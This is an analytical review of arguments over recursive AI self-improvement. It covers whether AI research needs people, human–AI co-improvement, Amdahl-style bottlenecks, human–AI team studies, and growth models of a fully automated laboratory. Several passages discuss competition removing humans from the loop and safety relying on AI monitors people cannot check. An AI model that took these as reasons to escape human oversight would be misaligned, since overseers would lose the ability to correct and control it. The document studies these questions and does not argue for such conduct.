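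Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on upbringing and environment. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop normal human intelligence, and a talented person 10,000 years ago would have had little to apply that talent to. People with exceptional IQs today don't take over the world or solve most of the great open problems. Chollet inferred that an AI with a superhuman brain wouldn't achieve much more than a bright person in the same environment.

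Yudkowsky thought that we can learn very little about how far intelligence can go from the differences between people, because all human brains have nearly the same size and design. No human could work alone to invent the strategy of Go and then beat the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did it in three days. He accepted that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but argued that this doesn't mean it needs a lot, or that collecting it takes 30 years.

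Chollet also argued that no individual human could build a human-level AI, since that takes a civilization, and that no individual AI could build a better AI either. Yudkowsky answered that single systems sometimes surpass what all of humanity has achieved at a task, as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, did at chess. Chollet's argument therefore needs a reason why AI research is different. One possible explanation is that much of AI research lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that let a program practise chess or Go without anyone else judging whether it has succeeded.

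Chollet also objected that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but thought it typically doesn't explode, because "no system exists in isolation". He considered scientific progress roughly linear, even though science gets ever more researchers and better tools.

Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but had no faster computers for their experiments, and he guessed that progress might speed up about 50-fold. He also pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. That growth is observed rather than guessed, but it comes from billions of people who trade with one another. It shows that feedback can overcome bottlenecks in a society, and is much weaker evidence about a machine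 on its own.

The reply shows that "intelligence needs an environment" is too vague to rule out an intelligence explosion. Whether one could happen depends on how much the machine needs from outside and how quickly it can get it. The reply does not establish that an explosion will happen, and Yudkowsky said he wasn't trying to show that.

Language models change how Chollet's point about stored knowledge applies to an isolated AI. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, compares such models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into a form that others can use. Unlike a feral child, who grows up with none of human culture, a language model gets much of it in pretraining. If somebody then disconnected the model from the internet, it would keep that knowledge but have no access to whatever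 civilization learned next.

### New social units and the conversation inside a model

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think it is a mistake to expect a single superintelligent mind. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups rather than upgrades to individual brains. Primate intelligence rose with the size of the group. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that none of their members understood, so that a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without grasping what the system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with billions and eventually trillions of AI agents.

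The history is suggestive, but it cannot show that people will remain necessary. Every earlier society of this kind consisted of humans because nothing else could talk, write or keep accounts. Evans and colleagues insist on keeping humans in the loop, but for a political reason. They want people and AI systems to check one another, as branches of government do, so that no concentration of intelligence regulates itself. That may be wise, but it doesn't imply that AI would stop improving without people.

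Their evidence from AI comes from an experimental study that two of them co-wrote. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined how models reason through 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two "reasoning models" that developers had trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before answering. They compared these with ordinary models built from the same base models.

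Kim and colleagues used another language model to count conversational behaviours in each chain of thought, such as asking a question and then answering it, switching to another point of view, or objecting to an earlier step. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought were 34.5 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to include questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to include a switch of perspective. The judging model also sorted the text into separate "voices" with different personalities and expertise. This sorting is partly a matter of interpretation, but the model did it reasonably well on transcripts of real debates with the names removed, assigning 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

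To test whether the conversation helps, the team altered the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the small distilled model. They picked a feature, or pattern of activity, that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

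The large effect of this small change may come more from checking than from conversation. A model that keeps interrupting its reasoning to express surprise is also more likely to look for mistakes, and strengthening the feature did make the model verify its results much more often. Strengthening a random conversational feature helped only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind.

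In the last set of experiments, the researchers trained small models on Countdown and rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. One model with 3 billion parameters went from almost no correct answers to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more often, although this was not rewarded. The team then first trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogues, and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue group reached 38% and the monologue group 28%. With a different small model, they reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps. In the first model, the version trained without any worked solutions eventually caught up with the dialogue group, so the dialogues sped up learning but did not improve the final result.

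These results support the idea that arguing with oneself improves reasoning, at least on puzzles like these. They don't show that a reasoner needs others to argue with, because a single network wrote all the voices, with no person or second machine taking part. If a group reasons better because its members challenge one another, a lone machine can apparently get some of the same benefit by arguing with itself. The models had learned from human writing, which is full of people arguing, so the study doesn't show whether a system trained without such writing would develop the same habit. The study also measured how well models solve problems, and none of its models improved the way AI systems work.

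### A society made only of AI copies

Yudkowsky told Chollet that it hardly matters whether we think of a machine as one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently. An AI that can run many copies of itself could form a research community without any people. Hall had accepted this in 2007, when he wrote that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that "emulates the scientific community".

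In his 2009 essay, Hall imagines that the 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do the work of any one of them, start 30,000 copies and resign, leaving their salaries to pay for rented servers. At first, the field's output stays the same. Then hardware gets cheaper at the rate of Moore's law, and the AIs' own research makes their software more efficient at about the same rate. Together, these gains multiply the size of the community by about 3.3 each year, so after ten years it does the work of roughly 5 billion people. Hall considers this the fastest realistic rate of self-improvement and expects bottlenecks to make the real process slower.

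It is unclear why this should be an upper limit. Hall calculated each researcher's contribution by dividing the field's progress by the number of researchers. If each researcher kept contributing that much, a community of billions would improve far faster than one of 30,000, but he kept its growth rate constant. That makes sense only if improvements get harder to find about as fast as the community grows. Half the growth in his example also comes from cheaper hardware, which the outside world supplies. Without it, the same arithmetic still gives an enormous research community with no people in it, equivalent to about 12 million humans after ten years.

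Trade and specialization don't require human partners. An AI that is good at software can buy chips from a company run by other AIs, and in Hall's account the number of AI minds in research grows as their cost falls. Most of Hanson's case also applies to AIs. If progress consists of many small innovations, a large population of AI researchers could make them and probably share them more easily than people do. Both arguments count against a solitary machine, and against a small secret project if the rest of the world has comparable AIs. They are much weaker against an AI laboratory that runs millions of copies and can use everything others publish.

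Hall's community of scientists escapes from dead ends because its members have different biases, but 30,000 copies of one AI would all start with the same ones. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* similarly argued that most language models have learned from nearly the same enormous collection of text, so joining two of them gains very little. The voices that Kim and colleagues found were more varied in personality and expertise than those of ordinary models, but they all drew on one network's knowledge.

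This looks more like a practical problem than a barrier. A laboratory could train several different designs, or give its copies different data and let them specialize. Evans and colleagues describe agents that already split into copies, give them separate subtasks and combine the results. People are also biologically similar, and their knowledge differs largely because they have lived different lives. Yudkowsky noted that human civilization taught itself and "didn't learn from aliens". A population of AIs might be able to do the same. But human civilization could test its ideas against the physical world, so the comparison supports the idea that a community of AIs could advance without people, but not that it could advance without access to data.

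A few of the arguments apply specifically to people. Hanson stressed that innovations come from diverse users as well as builders, and people are still the users whose needs most AI products have to meet. Some of what Chollet calls externalized intelligence exists only as the unwritten practical experience of people in laboratories and chip factories. AIs could learn these things from people without employing them as AI researchers, though it would take time. The case for co-improvement therefore depends on human researchers contributing something to the work itself that additional AIs could not.

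Judgement is a plausible candidate. Hall observed that most real improvements to a program change what the program is for, so the new version does something different but at least as good. A test written for the old version can't show whether the new one is at least as good, so somebody has to judge. In a community of copies, the researcher who proposes the change and the colleague who reviews it would tend to have the same blind spots.

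## The case that people and AI will improve AI together

If people are still better than AI at judging which research is worth doing, the best AI researchers may be teams of people and AI. Supporters of this view tend to predict that AI will improve through such collaboration and also recommend that it should, mostly because people could then steer the process. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a company might drop its human researchers once it can do without them, even if doing so is still dangerous.

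### From better tools to research services

Engelbart's 1962 plan for tools that help build better tools is an early version of the prediction. He recommended that a team of four to six people start with tools for computer programmers, since programming was the team's work. He treated the person, the machine, the working methods and the notation as one system, and he wanted to improve all of it except the person's inborn abilities. The strategy, which became known as "bootstrapping", needed people because computers in the 1960s couldn't do research.

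By 2019 AI could do small parts of AI research, such as searching for better network designs. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected this automation to spread to nearly all of AI research. In his model, the research consists of loosely connected jobs, including inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. A different AI service can do each job, so no service has to be good at all of them. Suppose one service finds a better training method, and another uses it to build a system that is better at inventing training methods. The technology would then have improved recursively without any AI rewriting itself.

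Drexler also argued on practical grounds that an AI rewriting itself alone would do worse, because it could learn only from its own experience. When thousands of copies of a system are in use, a central development service can pool their experience, build one upgrade, test it and send it to every copy.

This is a strong argument against the seed AI as the natural route to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that people will stay involved. In Drexler's model, people can take any role. He expected them to move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results, while progress per hour of human effort kept rising without an obvious limit. He called the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), his slides for a talk that January, describes the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".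 He recommends it largely for safety, because developers can test separate components and have independent systems check one another.

Genewein and colleagues think that weak improvement loops that involve people are arguably already running. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't prove that the gains build on one another.

### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster, of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, make both claims explicitly in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), a position paper without experiments. They define self-improvement as a process in which people build an AI that then improves itself without them. In co-improvement, people build the first system and then keep working with it. People are supposed to help the AI gain new abilities, while the AI makes them more knowledgeable and better at research.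 They call the intended result "co-superintelligence".

Under the proposal, people and AI would work together throughout a research project. They would look at where current models fail, pick a problem, build a benchmark for it, think up methods, plan the experiments, write and run the code, and analyze the errors. For example, an AI might sort thousands of wrong answers into types, and a researcher might notice that one type comes from a badly written test. They would then fix the test and start again. They would also work together on safety methods, the values that AI systems should follow, computing infrastructure, scientific writing and the use of results in products. The proposal also includes discussions among several people and several AIs.

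Weston and Foerster want developers to train AI directly for research collaboration. Language models became good at coding partly because companies put a lot of effort into it, so research collaboration should improve too if companies build benchmarks and training data for it.

They expect faster progress for two main reasons. First, people and AI are currently good at different things, and AI is not yet mature enough to do all the research itself. Second, past breakthroughs needed new data and new methods together. For example, they cite ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, a neural network that learned from it. Researchers went through many intermediate results and dead ends to find such combinations, so making researchers more productive should help them find the next one sooner.

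The history of breakthroughs is a good reason to think that people with AI will beat people without it, but a much weaker reason to think that they will beat AI without people, which is the comparison that matters here. To beat AI alone, people have to help the research more than they slow it down. The claim that AI isn't ready suggests that they do for now, but Weston and Foerster also expect AI eventually to surpass people by a large margin on every measure. If co-improvement succeeds, they expect it to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. So their argument about speed applies to a period of unknown length, and it gets weaker as co-improvement succeeds.

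The safety argument for collaboration could hold for longer. People who take part in every step have more chances to notice a problem and change direction. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that ignores what people need. AI could also help find its own flaws, and a system with superhuman skill in the theory of machine learning might make it possible to prove a design safe.

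But all of this requires people to understand what they are approving. A researcher who signs off on changes too complicated to check adds delay and very little safety. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly warns against keeping a human only "ceremonially" in the loop.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tests part of the proposal. Its AutoInteract framework generates coding tasks in which a simulated user answers questions, gives feedback and changes the requirements over several turns. Models trained on records of real conversations simulate these users. Agents that practised on these tasks improved more on both algorithmic problems and software engineering than agents with the baseline training. This suggests that developers can train an AI to collaborate better. The experiments didn't compare collaborative research with autonomous research, so they don't show whether collaboration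 is faster.

### Losses in the loop, and what counts as the "self"

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models now help improve AI but doubts that this will lead to a sudden takeoff. He thinks a takeoff needs a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each round brings bigger gains than the last, and no efficiency is lost as the loop runs. Lambert expects losses throughout, so he thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

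Some of the losses arise because AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's prediction error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. The best researchers get many methods to work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

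Adding more agents also helps less and less. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anybody can think of 300 useful tasks every day. An AI manager might be able to, but Lambert argues that AI managers will soon run into the same problem, because such similar agents tend to come up with similar solutions.

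His last source of friction is political. The largest experiments are very expensive, and company leaders decide which ones to pay for. Lambert doesn't consider this a large drag on progress, but he expects it to remain no matter how good the models get. Unlike the other two sources, it would keep people involved even if they had nothing left to contribute to the research.

The essay is most convincing about the research methods of early 2026, and Lambert expects the lossy phase to last only "a few years". His forecast of roughly linear progress already looks doubtful. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a Tech Policy Press article, reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models recently made about two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year, mostly because of AI assistance.

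Salvaggio is sceptical of what such benchmarks measure and asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Suppose a model writes most of the code for its successor. If the self is the model, it is doing only part of the job, since people still choose the goals, the data and the tests. The company as a whole is certainly improving itself, but that self includes its employees. Claims about self-improving AI can sound much stronger than they are when they are based on the company's progress and readers assume they describe the model alone.

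A developer who takes people out of the improvement loop has to replace their judgement with something else. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper's claim that every such loop relies on the assumption that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". For code, an automatic test often provides the signal. No such test exists for whether a research question is interesting or when to give up on an idea. Salvaggio's main evidence is a July 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they stuck with approaches that had clearly failed and made poor use of feedback. The study covered only two questions, but the agents failed where no automatic signal was available, as one would expect if Salvaggio is right.

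### How much the human steps slow everything down

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days. AI now does the steps that took 80 of those days, and does them ten times faster, in 8 days. People still do the other steps at the old pace, in 20 days. The project now takes 28 days, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 5.

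This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture that Lambert and many others apply to AI research. If *h* is the share of the original time that people's steps took, and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}.$$

The table shows what happens as the human share shrinks.

| Human share of the original time | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit for any AI |
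| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | none |

With a human share of 20%, making the AI ten times faster again raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Cutting the human share to 1% helps far more. People's steps also take up a larger share of the project's time as the AI gets faster. They account for 71% of the 28-day project, up from 20% before the AI sped up.

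The same formula shows why a large gain on one task can have a small effect on the whole project. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a step that takes 20% of a project's time. If AI makes that step 20 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster.

Real projects are more flexible than this. As *Between Spark and Silicon* notes, their steps don't all happen one after another, so a researcher can plan the next experiment while the AI runs the current one. People may also use AI to do more rather than finish sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats new ideas as the part of a project that only people can supply, mentions that agents could take on a larger number of routine problems in the same time. For example, a researcher who spends a day designing an experiment might have AI run a hundred variations of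 it instead of five.

Another version of the calculation allows people to move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and lets plenty of one kind of work partly make up for a shortage of another. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity with unlimited computing power then can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}},$$

where *L* is the amount of human labour, *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when tasks can more easily stand in for one another. If AI can do 80% of the tasks and *σ* is close to 0, the cap is about 5 times what people could do alone, the same as before. If *σ* is 0.5, the cap is 25 times. With 99% of the tasks automated and the same *σ*, it is 10,000 times.

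Nobody knows the right value of *σ* for AI research, so these numbers are only illustrations. But they show that AI research could become extremely fast even if it still needs people. So the need for people is a poor argument against an intelligence explosion unless the tasks that need them are a fairly large share of the work and nothing else can compensate.

Some of the slow steps don't involve people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can take a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. If 10 of the 20 slow days in the example were human work and the other 10 were spent waiting for results, removing the people would only raise the limit from 5 to 10.

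### Do mixed teams beat AI alone?

In the arithmetic, people only add time. The prediction that collaboration will last depends on whether they also improve the results, and chess is the best-known precedent. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at judging when to trust each program. Chess programs have since become so strong that this skill has lost most of its value. At ordinary playing speeds, a person is now more likely to weaken a top program than to help it.

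Something similar happened in many other tasks. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone, by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

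The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In an experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In the same researchers' experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

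Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI and had a person make the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. Again, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the effects allowed the second comparison. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which is closer to how a laboratory works, but the studies weren't designed to test whether the division of labour caused the improvement.

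For the new analysis, AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, starting from over 15,000 records. The three researchers still decided what to study and how, set the rules in advance, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. But they did very little of the work that would once have taken up most of the project's time.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments underestimate human–AI teams. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that the typical participant did about 30 tasks in one session, without practicing first or ever learning the right answers. Only ten papers included such feedback. When participants got both feedback and explanations from the AI, teams tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI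 working alone (*g* = 0.30). With explanations alone, they did worse (*g* = −0.31). The positive estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain, and none of the papers deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

People probably need practice to learn when an AI is wrong. Feedback helps most when it is quick and accurate, but in AI research it is often slow and noisy. By the time a team has learned where its AI makes mistakes, the team may be working with a new model that makes different mistakes.

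This evidence doesn't settle what would happen in a laboratory over several years. The experiments mostly involve short tasks with a known way to score the answer, and Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI can each attempt alone. In research, it may also be hard to tell in advance which partner is better. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that collaboration has a permanent advantage of its own. People help when they are better than the AI at part of the job and know which part. The number of such parts has been shrinking, and the kind of judgement that Salvaggio describes may be among the last at which people remain better.

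### Would competition push people out?

A company that keeps people in the loop for safety may progress more slowly than one that doesn't, and the gap widens as AI gets faster. Suppose two companies have identical AI. One has automated everything, while the other still has people do the steps that took 5% of the time before automation. If the AI is 10 times faster than people, the fully automated company is about 1.4 times as fast as the other. If the AI is 100 times faster, it is about 6 times as fast. The more cautious company falls behind unless people improve the results enough to make up for the lost speed, or all the competitors accept the same limits.

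Drexler responded to this argument in 2019 by distinguishing three ways people can be involved. They can do some of the research themselves, which can cause delays. They can also guide it by setting goals and assessing results, or monitor it so that they can step in if something looks dangerous. The research can continue while people guide or monitor it, because both happen outside the research loop. Drexler also thought basic research on algorithms needed little intervention, because its results don't affect the world until somebody builds an application.

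The reply works as long as the research never has to wait for a decision. If AI did a year's worth of research in a week, each monthly safety review would have to cover more than four years' worth. The reviewers could make the AI stop and wait, which would put them back in the loop, or they could rely on other AIs to tell them what to look at. Drexler expected AI to help with monitoring, but people's safety would then depend on AI monitors they can't fully check. AI research is also less separate from the world than it was in 2019, because the systems under development now include agents that can run code and use the internet.

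Drexler's argument is stronger for large strategic decisions. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. A strategy that people took years to work out can still include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. Drexler therefore expected leaders to keep their authority, because giving it up would increase their risk for less and less benefit. Lambert's point about who controls the computing budget supports this.

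People could then stay in charge of AI research long after they had stopped doing most of it. Weston and Foerster go further and hope for a world in which people are always a "necessary" part of research and decisions. But competition will not keep people necessary once the delay of waiting for them outweighs what their work adds.

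## The case that an automated laboratory could accelerate without people

If competition did push people out of AI research, their work would probably pass to thousands or millions of copies of automated researchers inside one company, rather than to a single machine. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion describe something like this, with the research community that Hall thought necessary but no humans in it.

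### A company staffed by copies

Eth and Davidson argue that AI able to do all the work of AI research could set off a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better software speeds up the search for still better software. The laboratory they describe needs no people and could run on fixed hardware, but it still has access to outside data.

Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers at once, and those researchers find a way to do the same thinking with half the computation. The same chips can then run 20,000. If the 20,000 halve the computation again in less time than the 10,000 took, progress speeds up, even though the AIs are no more intelligent and the company has not added any chips.

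A halving would normally consist of many small gains. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions that Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of that size.

Some prominent people and companies now take this idea seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats an "intelligence recursion" as a national security problem in which someone would have to steer a population of rapidly evolving AIs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Anthropic expects that, if this trend goes far enough and there is enough computing power, it would lead to a system that designs its own successor, but adds that this is not inevitable.

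Progress at a fully automated laboratory could still slow down. The term "recursive self-improvement" does not rule this out, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines "self-sustaining acceleration" instead (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026; introduced in a METR research note, 2026). This means AI progress that would keep speeding up even if staff, chips and all other outside inputs stopped growing.

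### A model of the loop

Most calculations start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. Ord explains how economists have adapted it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. The speed at which efficiency rises is then

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

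where *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If *λ* were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At 0.8, they make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other.

The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

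$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

If *β* is 0.3, each time efficiency doubles, the same researchers' percentage gain falls to 81% of what it was. With a constant human staff, growth therefore keeps slowing.

In an automated laboratory, the staff grows along with the software. If the company devotes an amount of computing power *C* to running AI researchers, its research labour is

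$$L = CA,$$

and putting this into the first equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

With *C* fixed, the percentage growth rate rises as *A* rises only if *λ* is greater than *β*, because the additional researchers then more than make up for the increasing difficulty of the research. If *λ* is less than *β*, the growth rate falls even though the laboratory is fully automated.

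Each doubling takes 2 to the power *β* − *λ* times as long as the one before. The table compares two invented cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | Years it takes if λ = 0.8, β = 0.3 | Years it takes if λ = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 4th | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 10th | 0.04 | 1.87 |
| All ten together | 3.3 | 13.9 |

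Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. The accelerating laboratory completes the tenth doubling in about 16 days. Taken literally, the equation implies that the software's efficiency would pass every finite level within three and a half years, which would require the loop to run faster and faster without limit.

Papers often call their key number *r*, but they don't all define it the same way. Ord's *r* is the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, whereas Forethought's is the ratio *λ*/*β*, the returns to software research. Both pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. But the same value of *r* can mean different speeds. If *λ* is 0.8, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last when Ord's *r* is 1.5, and 0.83 times as long when Forethought's is 1.5.

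Ord notes that this is a model of a "labour explosion", because *A* measures how much AI work a company gets from its chips, not how intelligent the AI is. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more effective. But the equation assumes that only labour limits the research, which makes it too optimistic.

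To estimate how far the acceleration would go, Davidson and Houlden's simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also requires values for the initial speed-up from automation, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, and the distance between today's software and the best possible software. An acceleration that began close to that limit would end early, however high the returns.

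### Estimating the returns

Nobody needs to know *λ* and *β* separately to tell whether the loop would accelerate. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. As Cunningham and colleagues show, the returns then equal one growth rate divided by the other:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

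The formula uses logarithmic growth rates, so it compares how many times each quantity doubles. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research effort combines staff, which grew two- to threefold a year at leading companies, and computing power for experiments, which they assume tripled annually. They assume that total effort also tripled each year. The returns are therefore exactly 1, which is the threshold.

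This result is sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth. The next table shows the result under the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Estimated yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
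| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

If research effort only doubled each year, all these returns would be about 1.6 times as high. The estimate of effort is very uncertain, because a proper figure would weight staff and computing power by what companies spend on each, which they don't publish. The formula also assumes that past trends were steady, so it gets less reliable as AI takes over more of the work.

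Evidence from other kinds of software doesn't settle it either. A 2024 survey of such estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, cited by Whitfill and Wu, found that returns above 1 are possible, but its data were imperfect and its results varied by field. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and gives higher odds for loops that also include improving chips or making more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) explains that combining loops helps because progress in one field can make research in another more productive, which can offset diminishing returns within each.

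Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do part of the research. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and how much capability increases as algorithms become more efficient. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rises by about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles. If the returns to research are 1, each point would have to make AI research 15% more productive to meet the condition.

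They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since early 2025. This figure is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' own guesses about how much AI speeds them up. On these numbers, the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But if the returns were 2.1, as in the last row of the table, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% gain would be enough to sustain the loop. The calibration is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers would settle the question than for judging where AI research stands.

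METR calls the calibration "very loose" and thinks nobody can rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

Another reason for caution is that AI may have taken the easiest gains first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it fills baskets quickly at first and then runs out of apples it can reach, so its early harvest is poor evidence of what it could do alone in the whole orchard. A more capable robot could reach higher branches, but the early harvest doesn't show how much higher.

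### How many researchers can work at once

In the growth model, *λ* stays the same however many researchers there are, so doubling their number from a million to two million would help as much, in percentage terms, as doubling it from ten to twenty. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such aids "parallelization technology". The aids available at a given moment limit how many researchers can be useful, and raising that limit also takes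 research.

AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more simultaneous runs but don't shorten each run. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating plans. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Copies of an AI can share what they know far more easily than people can, and developers could eventually make them more varied than people are. Trammell therefore expects a large jump in how many researchers can work together when AI takes over research, but a single jump doesn't permanently remove the limit on that number.

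The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard model still holds. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than the technology they are improving, growth still accelerates, though less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

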